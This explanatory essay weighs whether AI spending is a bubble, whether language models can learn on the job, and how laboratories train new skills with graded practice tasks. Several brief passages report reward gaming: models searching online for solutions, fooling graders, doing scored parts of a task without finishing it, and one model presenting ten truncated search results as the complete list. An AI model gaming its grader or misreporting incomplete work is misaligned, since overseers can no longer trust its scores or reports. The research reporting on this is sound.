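# Whether AI progress is a bubble or a steady takeover of economically valuable tasks

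## What the dispute is about

Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, technology companies have spent heavily on artificial intelligence, with much of the money going to data centres and chips. The resulting products use large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. People disagree sharply about where this leads. Some expect the systems to take over one kind of valuable work after another. Others expect them to stay useful for roughly what they do today, and think investors are acting irrationally.

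The word that comes up most in this argument is "bubble". An investment bubble is a period in which people price assets, or build capacity, far beyond what later earnings will justify. But people who argue about an AI bubble are usually arguing about three claims at once:

- AI assets, meaning shares in AI companies and the data centres behind them, are overpriced.
- The models are near the limit of what they can do.
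- The models will absorb valuable tasks one after another. AI absorbs a task when it comes to do the task at acceptable quality and at a lower total cost than people, so that firms hand it over.

The argument about money and the argument about AI's abilities draw on different evidence. Lee and Thompson (2025), in *Six reasons to think there’s an AI bubble*, noticed that everyone in the debate keeps citing the same few statistics, and that the choice of statistic shows which argument a person is having. People who think AI is a bubble cite how much the big technology companies spend, while their opponents cite how much those companies make. People who argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do) cite studies of how long a task AI can finish, or of whether it speeds programmers up. A person's side in one argument doesn't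 determine their side in the other.

### Four positions

| | Models near their limits | Models not near their limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Overpriced** | Buyers are paying for abilities that will never arrive | The technology keeps improving, but the people funding it won't earn back what they spent |
| **Not overpriced** | Present abilities, spread through the economy, earn enough to cover the price | Future abilities will earn enough, or might earn so much that the gamble is fair |

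Ed Zitron, a writer who digs through AI companies' finances, thinks the investment is overpriced and the models are near their limits. Bateman and Zitron (2025), in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, debated this on a podcast of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Zitron argued that developers are running out of good training data and gaining less from scale, so the models will always do pretty much what they do today. Jon Bateman, the host, asked him whether believing in a bubble requires believing that the technology is bad. Zitron eventually said that the financial side overrides any hope for the technology. So even he doesn't seem to need the claim that models are near their limits to conclude that the investment is overpriced.

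Half a year later, in *A Cold Shower for the AI Mania*, Raghuram Rajan (2026), an economist in Chicago, took AI's rapid improvement for granted but still worried about prices. He reports that language models can already write referee reports on his own research that rival those of human referees. He also thinks the market's euphoria may not be justified and points to the growing use of debt. Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, holds similar views. In Krugman's *A conversation with Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman* (2026), he calls AI "probably a bubble" and adds that it is likely to raise productivity a good deal, perhaps even transform it.

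Jason Furman, who held the same post under President Obama, comes closest in that conversation to defending the prices, though he says he takes different sides on different days. He owns a fund that holds shares across the whole world market, and he admits that this amounts to a bet that there is no bubble. He argues from what he calls "small probabilities of infinity". Suppose a company has a one in twenty chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing. A fair price is then 5, and buyers at that price will lose everything nineteen times out of twenty. In the same way, Furman argues, Bernstein could be right in 80 or 90 percent of possible futures and still be wrong on average. This argument holds only if there is a real chance that the models will become much more capable.

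Nouriel Roubini, the economist known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, expects the gains from AI to outweigh the combined effects of tariffs, fiscal risks and geopolitical shocks, according to Bloomberg's *Roubini Sees AI Boom Offsetting Risks From Trump to Geopolitics* (2026). His forecast is about the American economy, which can boom even while shareholders lose money.

The remaining combination, near the limits but fairly priced, has no obvious advocate. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, partly fits. Brown University (2026) reports a talk in which he treated language models as essentially a dead end. He wants systems with a "world model", which predict what the world will be like after they act and can therefore plan, and which learn from video, audio and scientific data as well as text. In that talk he criticized investment that counts on language models reaching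 human-level intelligence, which wouldn't apply to someone who invested with modest expectations. But he has also warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies cut their costs or raise their prices, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun warns AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic*, so he doesn't represent the view that AI investment is fairly priced. He also has a stake in the outcome because his own start-up sells the alternative, according to The Next Web's *The ‘godfather of AI’ called xAI a failure*.

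The position is coherent all the same. Spreadsheet software stopped getting dramatically better a long time ago and still makes money.

### Why neither answer settles the other

Lee and Thompson note that Americans overbuilt railways in the nineteenth century and internet infrastructure in the 1990s, though both technologies worked. Paul Krugman draws the same lesson from the dot-com years, arguing that the technology was very important but those who spent heavily on it captured little of the gain.

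Furman suggests that progress itself could hurt investors. Google could keep nearly the whole search market once it had become the best, but AI customers can easily switch to a rival. And as models improve, an older one is more often good enough. He compares them to cars whose top speed has risen from 200 miles an hour to 1,000. Racing drivers want the new car, but most other people are happy with the old one. If he is right, AI could keep improving while nearly all of the benefit goes to its users. Investors can also lose out if customers are slow to reorganise their firms, because chips wear out and loans fall due in the meantime.

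AI's limits don't imply that its market price is wrong. A price is too high or too low compared with what the asset will earn, so a limited technology can be a bargain. Such judgements are also very hard to get right. Furman called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when the market valued it above either Ford or General Motors although it made a tiny fraction as many cars. The shares have since risen so far that, he says, no collapse could now make that call correct.

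The dispute is also about which assets are overvalued. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, compares asking whether AI is overvalued to asking whether the internet was overvalued in 1996, when investors priced parts of it far too high and other parts too low. Stringham helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, so he is not a neutral observer. He acknowledges that a record share of fund managers in a November 2026 Bank of America survey said companies were overinvesting, and sees this as a sign that the market is beginning to separate spending from results.

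The claim about absorbing tasks is also separate. Firms would still need years to hand over what existing models can already do, even if the models stopped improving tomorrow. Some tasks would stay with people even as the models improved, for reasons unrelated to ability. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) lists rules that protect licensed professionals, the difficulty of giving AI a body, and many people's preference for a human therapist or judge.

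### Models, agents, tasks and jobs

A language model by itself takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it calls a tool, gets the result back as new text, and continues towards a goal. Given an overdue invoice, an agent might look up the original order, find that the amounts differ, and draft a message to the supplier. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, some form of memory, the instructions and the checks. The same model can finish a task in a good harness and fail at it in a poor one, so "what AI can do" depends on the harness as well as the model.

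A task is one piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a reconciled invoice. A job is the bundle of tasks for which an employer pays one worker. Tawil gives a stylised example in which four checkout kiosks and one employee who oversees them replace four cashiers. The machines take over a task, with customers doing the scanning. The job of looking after the checkout survives, but one person does it instead of four. In other cases, a machine could take over a task without anyone losing their job, because the rest of the bundle would still need doing.

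For AI to absorb a task, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The system has enough ability to do the task at all.
2. It does the task reliably enough, time after time.
3. It has access to the information and tools that the task requires.
4. The total cost comes out below the cost of having a person do it.

For example, Bateman, who had recently married, used ChatGPT to work out whether to file his taxes jointly or separately. It could do the sums, and he typed in the two incomes, the student loans and the relevant tax details. A search engine would have returned generic advice, and an accountant would have cost more than the question was worth to him. Zitron objected that ChatGPT was unreliable. He said the idea terrified him because a mistake could mean an audit or a fine, and the system generates a new answer each time with no named expert behind it. Bateman replied that people misread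 search results too, and that ChatGPT should be compared with what he would otherwise have done. He also checked that the figures were plausible.

A firm's total cost of using an AI system is the price of running it, plus the cost of the time people spend checking its work, plus the damage from each missed mistake multiplied by how often that happens. The firm has to compare this with the same sum for a human worker, who also makes mistakes. It can often make up for poor reliability with more checking, as long as the checking costs less than the system saves. Tawil expects that even firms with many AI agents would, at least in the short term, keep people to set direction, give feedback and verify results, above all in law, medicine and finance.

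No accountant lost work in Bateman's example, because he had already decided not to hire one. A lot of AI use may likewise be valuable to the user without showing up in anyone's payroll.

LeCun and Zitron both believe that investors are subsidising customers' use of AI. If they are right, some tasks are cheaper to hand over to AI now than they will be once AI companies charge what the service costs, and a financial bust could send a few of those tasks back to people. This is probably the strongest link between the claim about prices and the claim about tasks.

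### The first step fallacy

The argument about AI's limits is much older than the companies involved. In a survey of machine translation, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) recalled that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half of his working time on it. By 1960 he had turned against the field's main ambition, fully automatic, high-quality translation. In a passage quoted by Asia Times (2020), he called it "just a dream" for the foreseeable future and wrote that pursuing it had kept researchers and their sponsors from being satisfied with partly automated translation.

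Bar-Hillel's reason had to do with knowledge of the world. Warren Weaver, who had done much to get the field started, had suggested that one can work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. In an appendix, Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy. His example was "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. Readers know the pen is a playpen because they know how big toy boxes, writing pens and playpens are. A program could be given that one fact. But as Macklovitch (1995) explains, people have an endless supply of such facts because they infer them on the spot, and Bar-Hillel found it inconceivable that a machine would ever do so as spontaneously.

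The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later made Bar-Hillel's general point famous as the "first step fallacy", the mistake of thinking that an early success shows that the same path leads to the goal. For example, climbing a hill gives a person no reason to think that more climbing will get him to the sky.

The standard reply lists things that critics called impossible and engineers later achieved through steady work. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong, which robot arms now play. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. People now translate menus and contracts on their phones, despite Bar-Hillel's doubts about machine translation.

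The eventual success of machine translation is a good reason to distrust anyone who says "never", but it is weaker evidence about whether a particular approach will succeed, or when. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Machine translation became good only after researchers replaced the hand-written rules that Bar-Hillel was criticising with systems that learn from examples. These systems rely heavily on Weaver's idea of using the surrounding words, at a scale nobody could have tried in 1960. The sponsors of the 1960s had overpaid for a technology that did eventually arrive, and they cut their funding six years after Bar-Hillel's article.

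### The camps

Bateman separates critics who attack the technology from those who attack the finances. LeCun belongs mainly in the first group, as does Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded two AI companies. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, Marcus doubts the bet that one of today's companies will build AGI. Zitron and Bernstein focus mostly on the finances, though they disagree about how good the technology is.

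Tawil sorts opinion about AI's effect on work into three loose groups. The "alarmed", among them Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek, expect AI to replace a large part of office work within about a decade. They point to growing computing power, better training methods and the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, and they doubt that new jobs will appear fast enough. The "patient", such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect change over several decades. They think the present kind of model has basic limitations, and that errors, unusual cases and the slow reorganisation of firms will slow change further. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more opportunities for human work than it removes. The excited and the alarmed can agree about which tasks AI will take over and disagree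 only about what the people who used to do them will do next.

The alarmed and the patient do disagree about the tasks, partly over whether today's shortfalls are differences of degree that better models and harnesses will close, or whether human workers have some ability that the models lack altogether. Sceptics most often cite on-the-job learning, the lasting improvement that a worker gets from experience and feedback in a particular workplace.

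## Whether language models lack the ability to learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, bases this objection on his own work. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he says he had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools to tidy up automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. He rates the models five out of ten at these tasks, which he finds impressive, but says they don't improve with practice. His human editors became very good because they noticed small things and thought hard about what the audience liked. With a model, he could only rewrite the instructions. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker without any practice.

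In a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) recalls a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this answer misses why employers value people, who can learn such tasks from feedback and practice. He argues that it would not be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for that laboratory's next small task.

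The whole argument goes like this:

1. Most jobs depend on skills and knowledge that people pick up in one particular workplace.
2. Current models don't keep what they learn there.
3. Training a model in advance on every such skill costs more than it earns.
4. So models may do many separate tasks, but they can't take over whole jobs.

Patel supports the point about cost by noting that AI companies pay for practice tasks that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argues that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But a company that doesn't know whether models will soon learn on the job has good reason to train them for work it can sell now while it researches on-the-job learning.

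In June he guessed that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear. But he expects models to gain the ability to learn on the job in stages, reaching human level perhaps five to ten years after the first versions. After that he expects enormous effects, because copies of a model could pool what each had learned in a different job.

### Weights, context and notes

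An AI system can keep its experience in three places. The first is the model's weights, the numbers inside the neural network that training adjusts. Developers normally change the weights only before release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that training and deployment are separate, so a model isn't learning while users talk to it.

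A model can also learn quickly from its context, the text it is currently reading. Patel describes writing an essay with a model whose suggestions were bad for four paragraphs. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, the suggestions became good. By the end of the session, the model had lost what it had learned.

The harness can also save written notes and put them back into the context later. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and clues tattooed on his body.

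*Continual Learning Exam (2026)*, a test of AI agents on professional work, puts all of this into one formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness stores outside the weights, and e for the latest experience. U is the procedure that turns the old state and the experience into a new state. When the weights are frozen, only s changes.

Each way of storing what a model learns has a weakness. Changing the weights can overwrite older abilities, a problem researchers have known about since 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting. The context is limited in length and is lost when the session ends. Notes last, but they hold only what someone thought to write down. Patel complains that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undoes an improvement they had worked out together because the summary of their session left out the reason for it.

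Whether a system with good notes "learns" depends partly on the definition. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* uses a working definition that includes memory, revised instructions and new weights, as long as using the system leads to a lasting improvement. That is probably the right definition for an employer, since it doesn't matter to them where the improvement is stored.

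### Other reasons for the same doubt

In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes starts from how the models work, whereas Patel starts from what jobs demand. A person's brain keeps changing over the months she spends learning a subject. A model with frozen weights can imitate what she says, but to learn as she does, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes using only its temporary internal activity.

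Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment. Developers train a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context and ask it to go beyond them. A person could do this in weeks or months, because each chapter changes how she reads the next. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail, because it handles each new word in a fixed number of steps and starts each time with no better understanding of the textbook than before. Writing notes wouldn't help, because it would understand them no better than the textbook.

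Nobody has run this experiment, and the model might get around the problem by writing out intermediate explanations and building on them, which would give it many more steps. Developers could also train it to write explanations that it can easily use. Even if Byrnes is right, the problem matters more for inventing a new branch of mathematics than for most office work. A laboratory's way of preparing slides is specific to that laboratory, but it involves concepts that the model already has. Byrnes himself warns readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or can't possibly scale to superintelligence.

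Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, thinks models are good at problems whose solutions were in their training data, and at close neighbours of those problems. He thinks a model that can do one task often can't do a very similar one, though a person usually could. He also thinks models go wrong on long tasks once the work becomes more complicated than the patterns they memorised. If he is right, even a perfect memory of the workplace wouldn't be enough. Patel is much more impressed by the models, and wrote in June that they were really reasoning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sounds closer to Ruthenis. He told Patel in November 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

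Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, and David Silver argue in *The Era of Experience* (2025) that systems trained only on human data are approaching a limit. They want agents that learn over long streams of experience from the measurable effects of their actions. LeCun's call for systems that predict the results of their actions comes from a similar worry. But Silver and Sutton also believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation for such agents.

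Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes their paper at length and doesn't see what is new in it. He says developers already train models on outcomes as well as human text, so he can't tell where the old method stops and "experience" begins.

### Replies to the argument

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, spends more of that article on Patel's June essay, and thinks Patel's difficulties are largely a "skill issue". If a few rewritten paragraphs are enough to teach a model Patel's style, Patel could start every session with a collection of past edits. If Claude Code undoes an improvement, someone can add a comment to the code explaining why the improvement was made. Mowshowitz also thinks the saxophone comparison is unfair, since a user can send in the same student, in the same state of mind, as often as he likes, with a library of notes and any useful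 tools.

These fixes would probably help a podcast a lot. But they still leave the user a good deal of work that Patel's editors did for themselves, which is to notice what is worth saving and put it into words.

The most careful reply came from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in a comment under the June essay. He suspects that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that adjusts a model towards its more successful attempts, could do the same. He thinks it currently works worse for two reasons:

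- Models are worse at judging their own work, especially once training gives them an incentive to fool the judge.
- They learn less from each example.

He argues that both are differences of degree and that both are shrinking. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning (extra training on examples of the work) with a little reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks. A model could even run the training itself, though nobody had yet sold this as an easy-to-use feature.

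This is central to Patel's point about cost. The macrophage example works because skilled people need a lot of time to build a custom training pipeline. If a model could build one overnight from the biologist's corrections, the pipeline would cost much less. But the number of examples it needed would still matter. A laboratory with thirty labelled slides can't use a method that needs thirty thousand, whether the gap is one of kind or degree.

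Mowshowitz argues that people are expensive to train too. An American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, which the public has to subsidise. A firm might spend a comparable sum on training a model, but it could then copy the result. Patel agrees that it makes sense to teach a model to use common tools once and for all, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

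Greenblatt guesses that most useful tasks have some bottleneck other than learning on the job. He wrote that the coding agents of mid-2025 usually failed because they were bad at acting as agents or got confused. Mowshowitz adds that Patel is an exceptional performer in an unusual job, and that most white-collar hours go to less particular work. The rest of the argument depends on the premise about workplace skills, but none of the three men has data on it, and they rely on experience and intuition.

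In another comment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, says he expects developers to add a round of training on real work every week, and eventually every day, though the early versions would be clumsy. He gives even odds of proper learning on the job by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to be speeding up AI research by then. Patel's December essay calls a version of this idea super implausible. He doubts that an automated researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child could solve a problem that has defeated people for most of a century. That isn't obviously right, since engineers can build machines with abilities they lack themselves, such as aeroplanes that fly. Patel's doubt is stronger if good research takes years of learning on the job, which it may well do.

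Even if Patel is right about all of this, models would still take over many tasks, as he says himself. Mowshowitz thinks they would transform the economy anyway, because firms would rearrange work around what the models can do instead of waiting for a model that can do a job designed for a person. Stores, for example, rearranged checkout around kiosks that can't learn on the job.

### Experiments from 2026

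*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is the cleanest test of whether models improve with experience. It gives AI systems long runs of related problems in six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. Each run has a hidden pattern that a system can discover only as it goes along. In one run, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names, where electronics prices are in cents and other prices are in dollars. It scores higher when it needs fewer exploratory searches. Partway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

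A strong model could score well on such problems without learning anything. So Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its experience of earlier problems and once starting afresh each time, and calculated:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25 percent.

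The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only the full history of its earlier attempts in its context, gained 25.4 percent. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 percent with the plain history but 8.6 percent with an elaborate memory system called ACE, and this ACE set-up cost more than any other. Bad notes can do harm, because agents held on to early mistakes and applied old lessons where they no longer fitted.

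The gain also varied by field. The best system learned clearly in sales forecasting and in monitoring radio signals, but barely at all in poker, coding or the study of disease outbreaks. The radio task requires the system to remember transmitters that have gone silent, which is more like keeping a list than learning a skill.

These results count against the claim that language models can't learn from experience at all, but they fall far short of an editor who gets better every month. The runs contained only tens of problems. The 25 percent is a share of the gap between the system's score without experience and the maximum score, so it doesn't show how people would have done. Asawa and colleagues also didn't test any method that changes the model's weights.

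*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes a model's weights. It uses one model in two roles. The "teacher" sees a question and an expert's worked example, while the "student" sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training moves its word-by-word probabilities towards the teacher's. The model gradually learns to do without the example what it could previously do only with the example in its context. Because the student practises on its own answers, training disturbs its older abilities less than copying the expert would.

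In a test of whether the teacher was good enough, a small open model chose the right software tool for 42 percent of requests by itself, and for 100 percent when each request came with its own matching demonstration, which makes the second figure less impressive than it sounds. More importantly, one model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in turn, and kept the earlier skills as it learned new ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, its performance on each skill dropped once training on the next began.

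This supports Greenblatt's side of the dispute. If training can move a lesson from the context into the weights, in-context learning looks like a first stage of lasting learning rather than an inferior substitute for it. But the researchers chose the skills and supplied the demonstrations, whereas the biologist's assistant would have to work out from a few offhand corrections that there was something to learn.

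*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to real jobs. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same role. In one task, an engineer maintains an old processor design. She checks which later fixes affect her company's chips, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets them through a security review and writes a notice for customers. Each assignment builds on the previous ones, and the agent must pass it to see the next. Passing requires satisfying every item on a checklist, with an average of 27 items.

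The weights stayed frozen throughout, and the agents kept their notes from one task to the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, completed 42.2 percent of the assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it completed 47.7 percent and finished all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

Scores are bound to fall towards the end of a series because an agent that fails one assignment automatically fails all the later ones. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily show a failure to learn. Opus 5 reached the second assignment in 103 tasks and passed it in 68, or 66 percent. It reached the fifth in 40 tasks and passed it in 28, or 70 percent, even though the checklists get longer. The tasks in which it got that far were probably easier, which raises the later pass rate, but there is no sign here that its performance collapses as the job goes on.

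The exam also has no run in which the agents start each task with their memory wiped. Its creators say that comparing against such a run would be the way to measure what the retained knowledge contributes. Until someone does this, the exam shows that long professional assignments are hard for current agents, but gives little evidence of how much of the difficulty comes from learning.

Opus 5 passed the opening assignment at the first attempt in 95 of 120 tasks, which professionals had based on their own work and files. This result counts against the strong form of Ruthenis's view. A system that could handle only the problems in its training data and very similar ones shouldn't do this well, unless those problems now cover so much work that the distinction no longer matters to an employer.

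### How the predictions have fared

In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they call continual learning, and that it would count as real progress. The year isn't over. Datawizz, a start-up that sells tools and isn't the kind of laboratory he meant, launched a feature named "Continuous Learning" in January. It feeds data from models in use back into their training, according to BriefGlance's *Datawizz Aims to End Stagnant AI with Continuous Learning* (2026). The big developers' agents have memory and reusable skills. *Continual Learning Exam* places products such as Claude Cowork and Codex on the lowest of its five tiers of continual learning, with early signs of the next.

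So the forecast looks half right in substance, but whether it holds as worded is unsettled. The wording was always a weak test, because companies can call a product what they like. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a post from January 2026, argues that a developer wouldn't achieve continual learning by collecting its users' successful coding sessions and training a new model on them every month.

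Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up receipts and invoices. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to bet on earlier dates for both.

Ruthenis made one forecast that had a clear date and could be checked against a score. In March 2025 he mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of that year, though he allowed that it might take much longer. Epoch AI, which runs the test, added a harder tier that July, on which the best system then scored about 5 percent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that a system scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version in September 2026. By that tougher standard, his forecast was less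 than a year too early, which is close for a pessimist. He had also warned that his other predictions might not hold if AI solved mathematics, and saturating this test is a step toward that, though it isn't the same thing.

He also predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. This is much harder to grade, because he didn't name a measure and he described the benchmark gains he expected from later models as meaningless. His main forecast, that language models will be no more than useful tools in the 2030s, has years to run.

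### Moving the goalposts

AI optimists often accuse sceptics of changing the test every time a model passes it. Patel admits that the accusation is often fair, but defends changing the test. If someone had shown him Gemini 3 (Google's model from late 2025) in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, but it didn't. He concludes that intelligence and work involve more than he had realised, and that his old definition of AGI was too narrow.

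Patel can reasonably revise which abilities he thinks AGI requires, as long as he doesn't change what he means by AGI. He defines it by a result, the complete automation of 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He guessed that understanding language, learning from a few examples and reasoning would produce that result. Models acquired these abilities and the jobs are still there, so his guess was wrong, just as people were once wrong about chess.

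Because AI companies aren't earning trillions, he infers that the models lack some ability. But low revenue can have other causes, such as slow adoption, which he dismisses as an excuse. He also expects that by 2030 the models will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions, and that he will then be saying they still need "X, Y, and Z". If the missing ability can be anything, and the only evidence for it is that some jobs remain, only full automation could prove him wrong.

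A reader of *A Bear Case* complained that Ruthenis's list of observations that would change his mind seemed to amount to waiting until the models were already AGI. Another reader defended him, arguing that people have repeatedly picked some task as proof of general intelligence and then seen a narrow machine do it, so the remaining tests are bound to be close to general intelligence itself. That is a fair point about the history, but the second reader accepted that if only the last tests count, there may be no warning before AGI arrives.

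Forecasters can avoid this problem by naming the ability, the test and the date beforehand. Patel's guess that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would go away doesn't meet this standard, because it applies only if AI progress had stopped in June 2025. His bet about learning on the job does. He imagines hiring an AI video editor and asks whether, after six months, it understands his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a person would. If an AI passes that test and his human editors still have their jobs, then a lack of continual learning wasn't what kept AI from replacing them.

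## Training models on one skill after another

Developers can already teach a model a new work skill, though they do it before release and for all users at once. The main method is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software can score. Developers do most of this work privately, but Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers about it for Epoch AI.

### How a laboratory adds a skill

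To train a model to turn raw sales data into a spreadsheet table of revenue by region, a laboratory needs hundreds of practice tasks of the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes how the creators of an open model started with 10,000 tasks and kept about 2,000 after removing those that the model had no hope of passing, those that were too easy and some others.

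The laboratory then builds a practice environment, which here would be a copy of Excel filled with realistic data. Many such copies are bad. One researcher complained that most people "vibe code a buggy website", which is no use for training. A copy can also be too tidy. A model that had practised only on complete search results would never learn to look for missing ones. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a computer-parts shop where a search returns at most ten results and gives no warning that there are more. When asked for all the November orders of a product, GPT-5.2 got ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

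The next part is the scoring rule, or grader, which might compare the finished table with a correct one, run a set of tests, or have another model go through a checklist. Interviewees worried most about models gaming the score, for example by searching for the solution online or finding the corrected code in a later version of the same project. In a second study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) first rewarded the model for parts of an attempt. The model learned to do those parts without finishing the job, so they switched to one score at the end.

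The model then attempts each task many times. A widely used method gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of all attempts at the same task

If 4 of 16 attempts pass (scoring 1) and 12 fail (scoring 0), the average score is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, so the passes get 0.75 and the failures get −0.25. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the passes and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the failures. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change.

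Finally, the laboratory tests the model on tasks it hasn't seen. If these tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks, they share its tools, its templates and any weakness in its grader. Success on them shows that training worked, but the model may still struggle in a real office.

### Why coding and mathematics came first

A mathematics problem has one right answer and usually needs no environment. Programmers already write tests for their code, and it costs little to set up a copy of a software project. So a laboratory can score millions of attempts without paying anyone to read them. But even in coding, tests miss part of what makes work good. An experienced engineer would prefer some passing solutions to others because they will be easier to maintain.

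For work that people judge by taste, a laboratory can train a model with a reward model, a network that has learned from people's preferences to score a whole answer. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with rule-based checking on copies of a small model. One copy practised competition mathematics with a rule that checked the final answer, and the other practised open-ended requests with a reward model. On a conversation test, where a judge compares each answer with another model's, the original model won 4.3 percent of the time, the mathematics copy 29.9 percent and the reward-model copy 61.2 percent. More surprisingly, the two copies scored nearly the same on a standard mathematics test, at 79.8 and 79.2 percent, up from 71.6.

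Models can therefore be trained on tasks without checkable answers. But in this experiment one model supplied the rewards and another judged the conversations, so the result shows that a model can learn to produce conversations that AI judges generally rate highly. Patel's editors had to learn what one podcast's audience likes, which no existing reward model has been trained to predict.

Delayed results cause a different problem. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out that when a model simply passes or fails a long task, the result carries at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the attempt ran to a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that is at most one bit per million tokens. Partial credit gives the model more to learn from. On their office tasks, Mehta and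 colleagues found that in four attempts the model fully passed only 16.8 percent of tasks at least once, but earned some reward on 82.7 percent, counting a little credit for effort. But partial credit is hard to give for a marketing plan whose effect on sales appears a year later, and a laboratory can't rerun the year sixteen times to compare attempts.

### A return to expert systems?

Start-ups now build and sell practice environments, as do firms such as Surge AI and Mercor that used to sell mainly human-labelled data. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments in a year. A laboratory pays roughly four or five times as much for exclusive use. Demand is growing fastest for environments that cover office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

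The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls this approach "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares today's models to a child whose parents have drilled him from birth for one exam. He thinks the models would be much worse without the examples and practice tasks that experts write for them. He infers from the need for this effort that they lack the "core of learning" that a real AGI would have. He admits that his evidence is "theoretically just vibes", and says the argument moved him only slightly towards expecting AGI later.

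Patel quotes this passage with approval and adds an example from robotics. People can do useful work with today's robots by remote control after very little training, so he thinks the hardware is good enough. Yet companies go into a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

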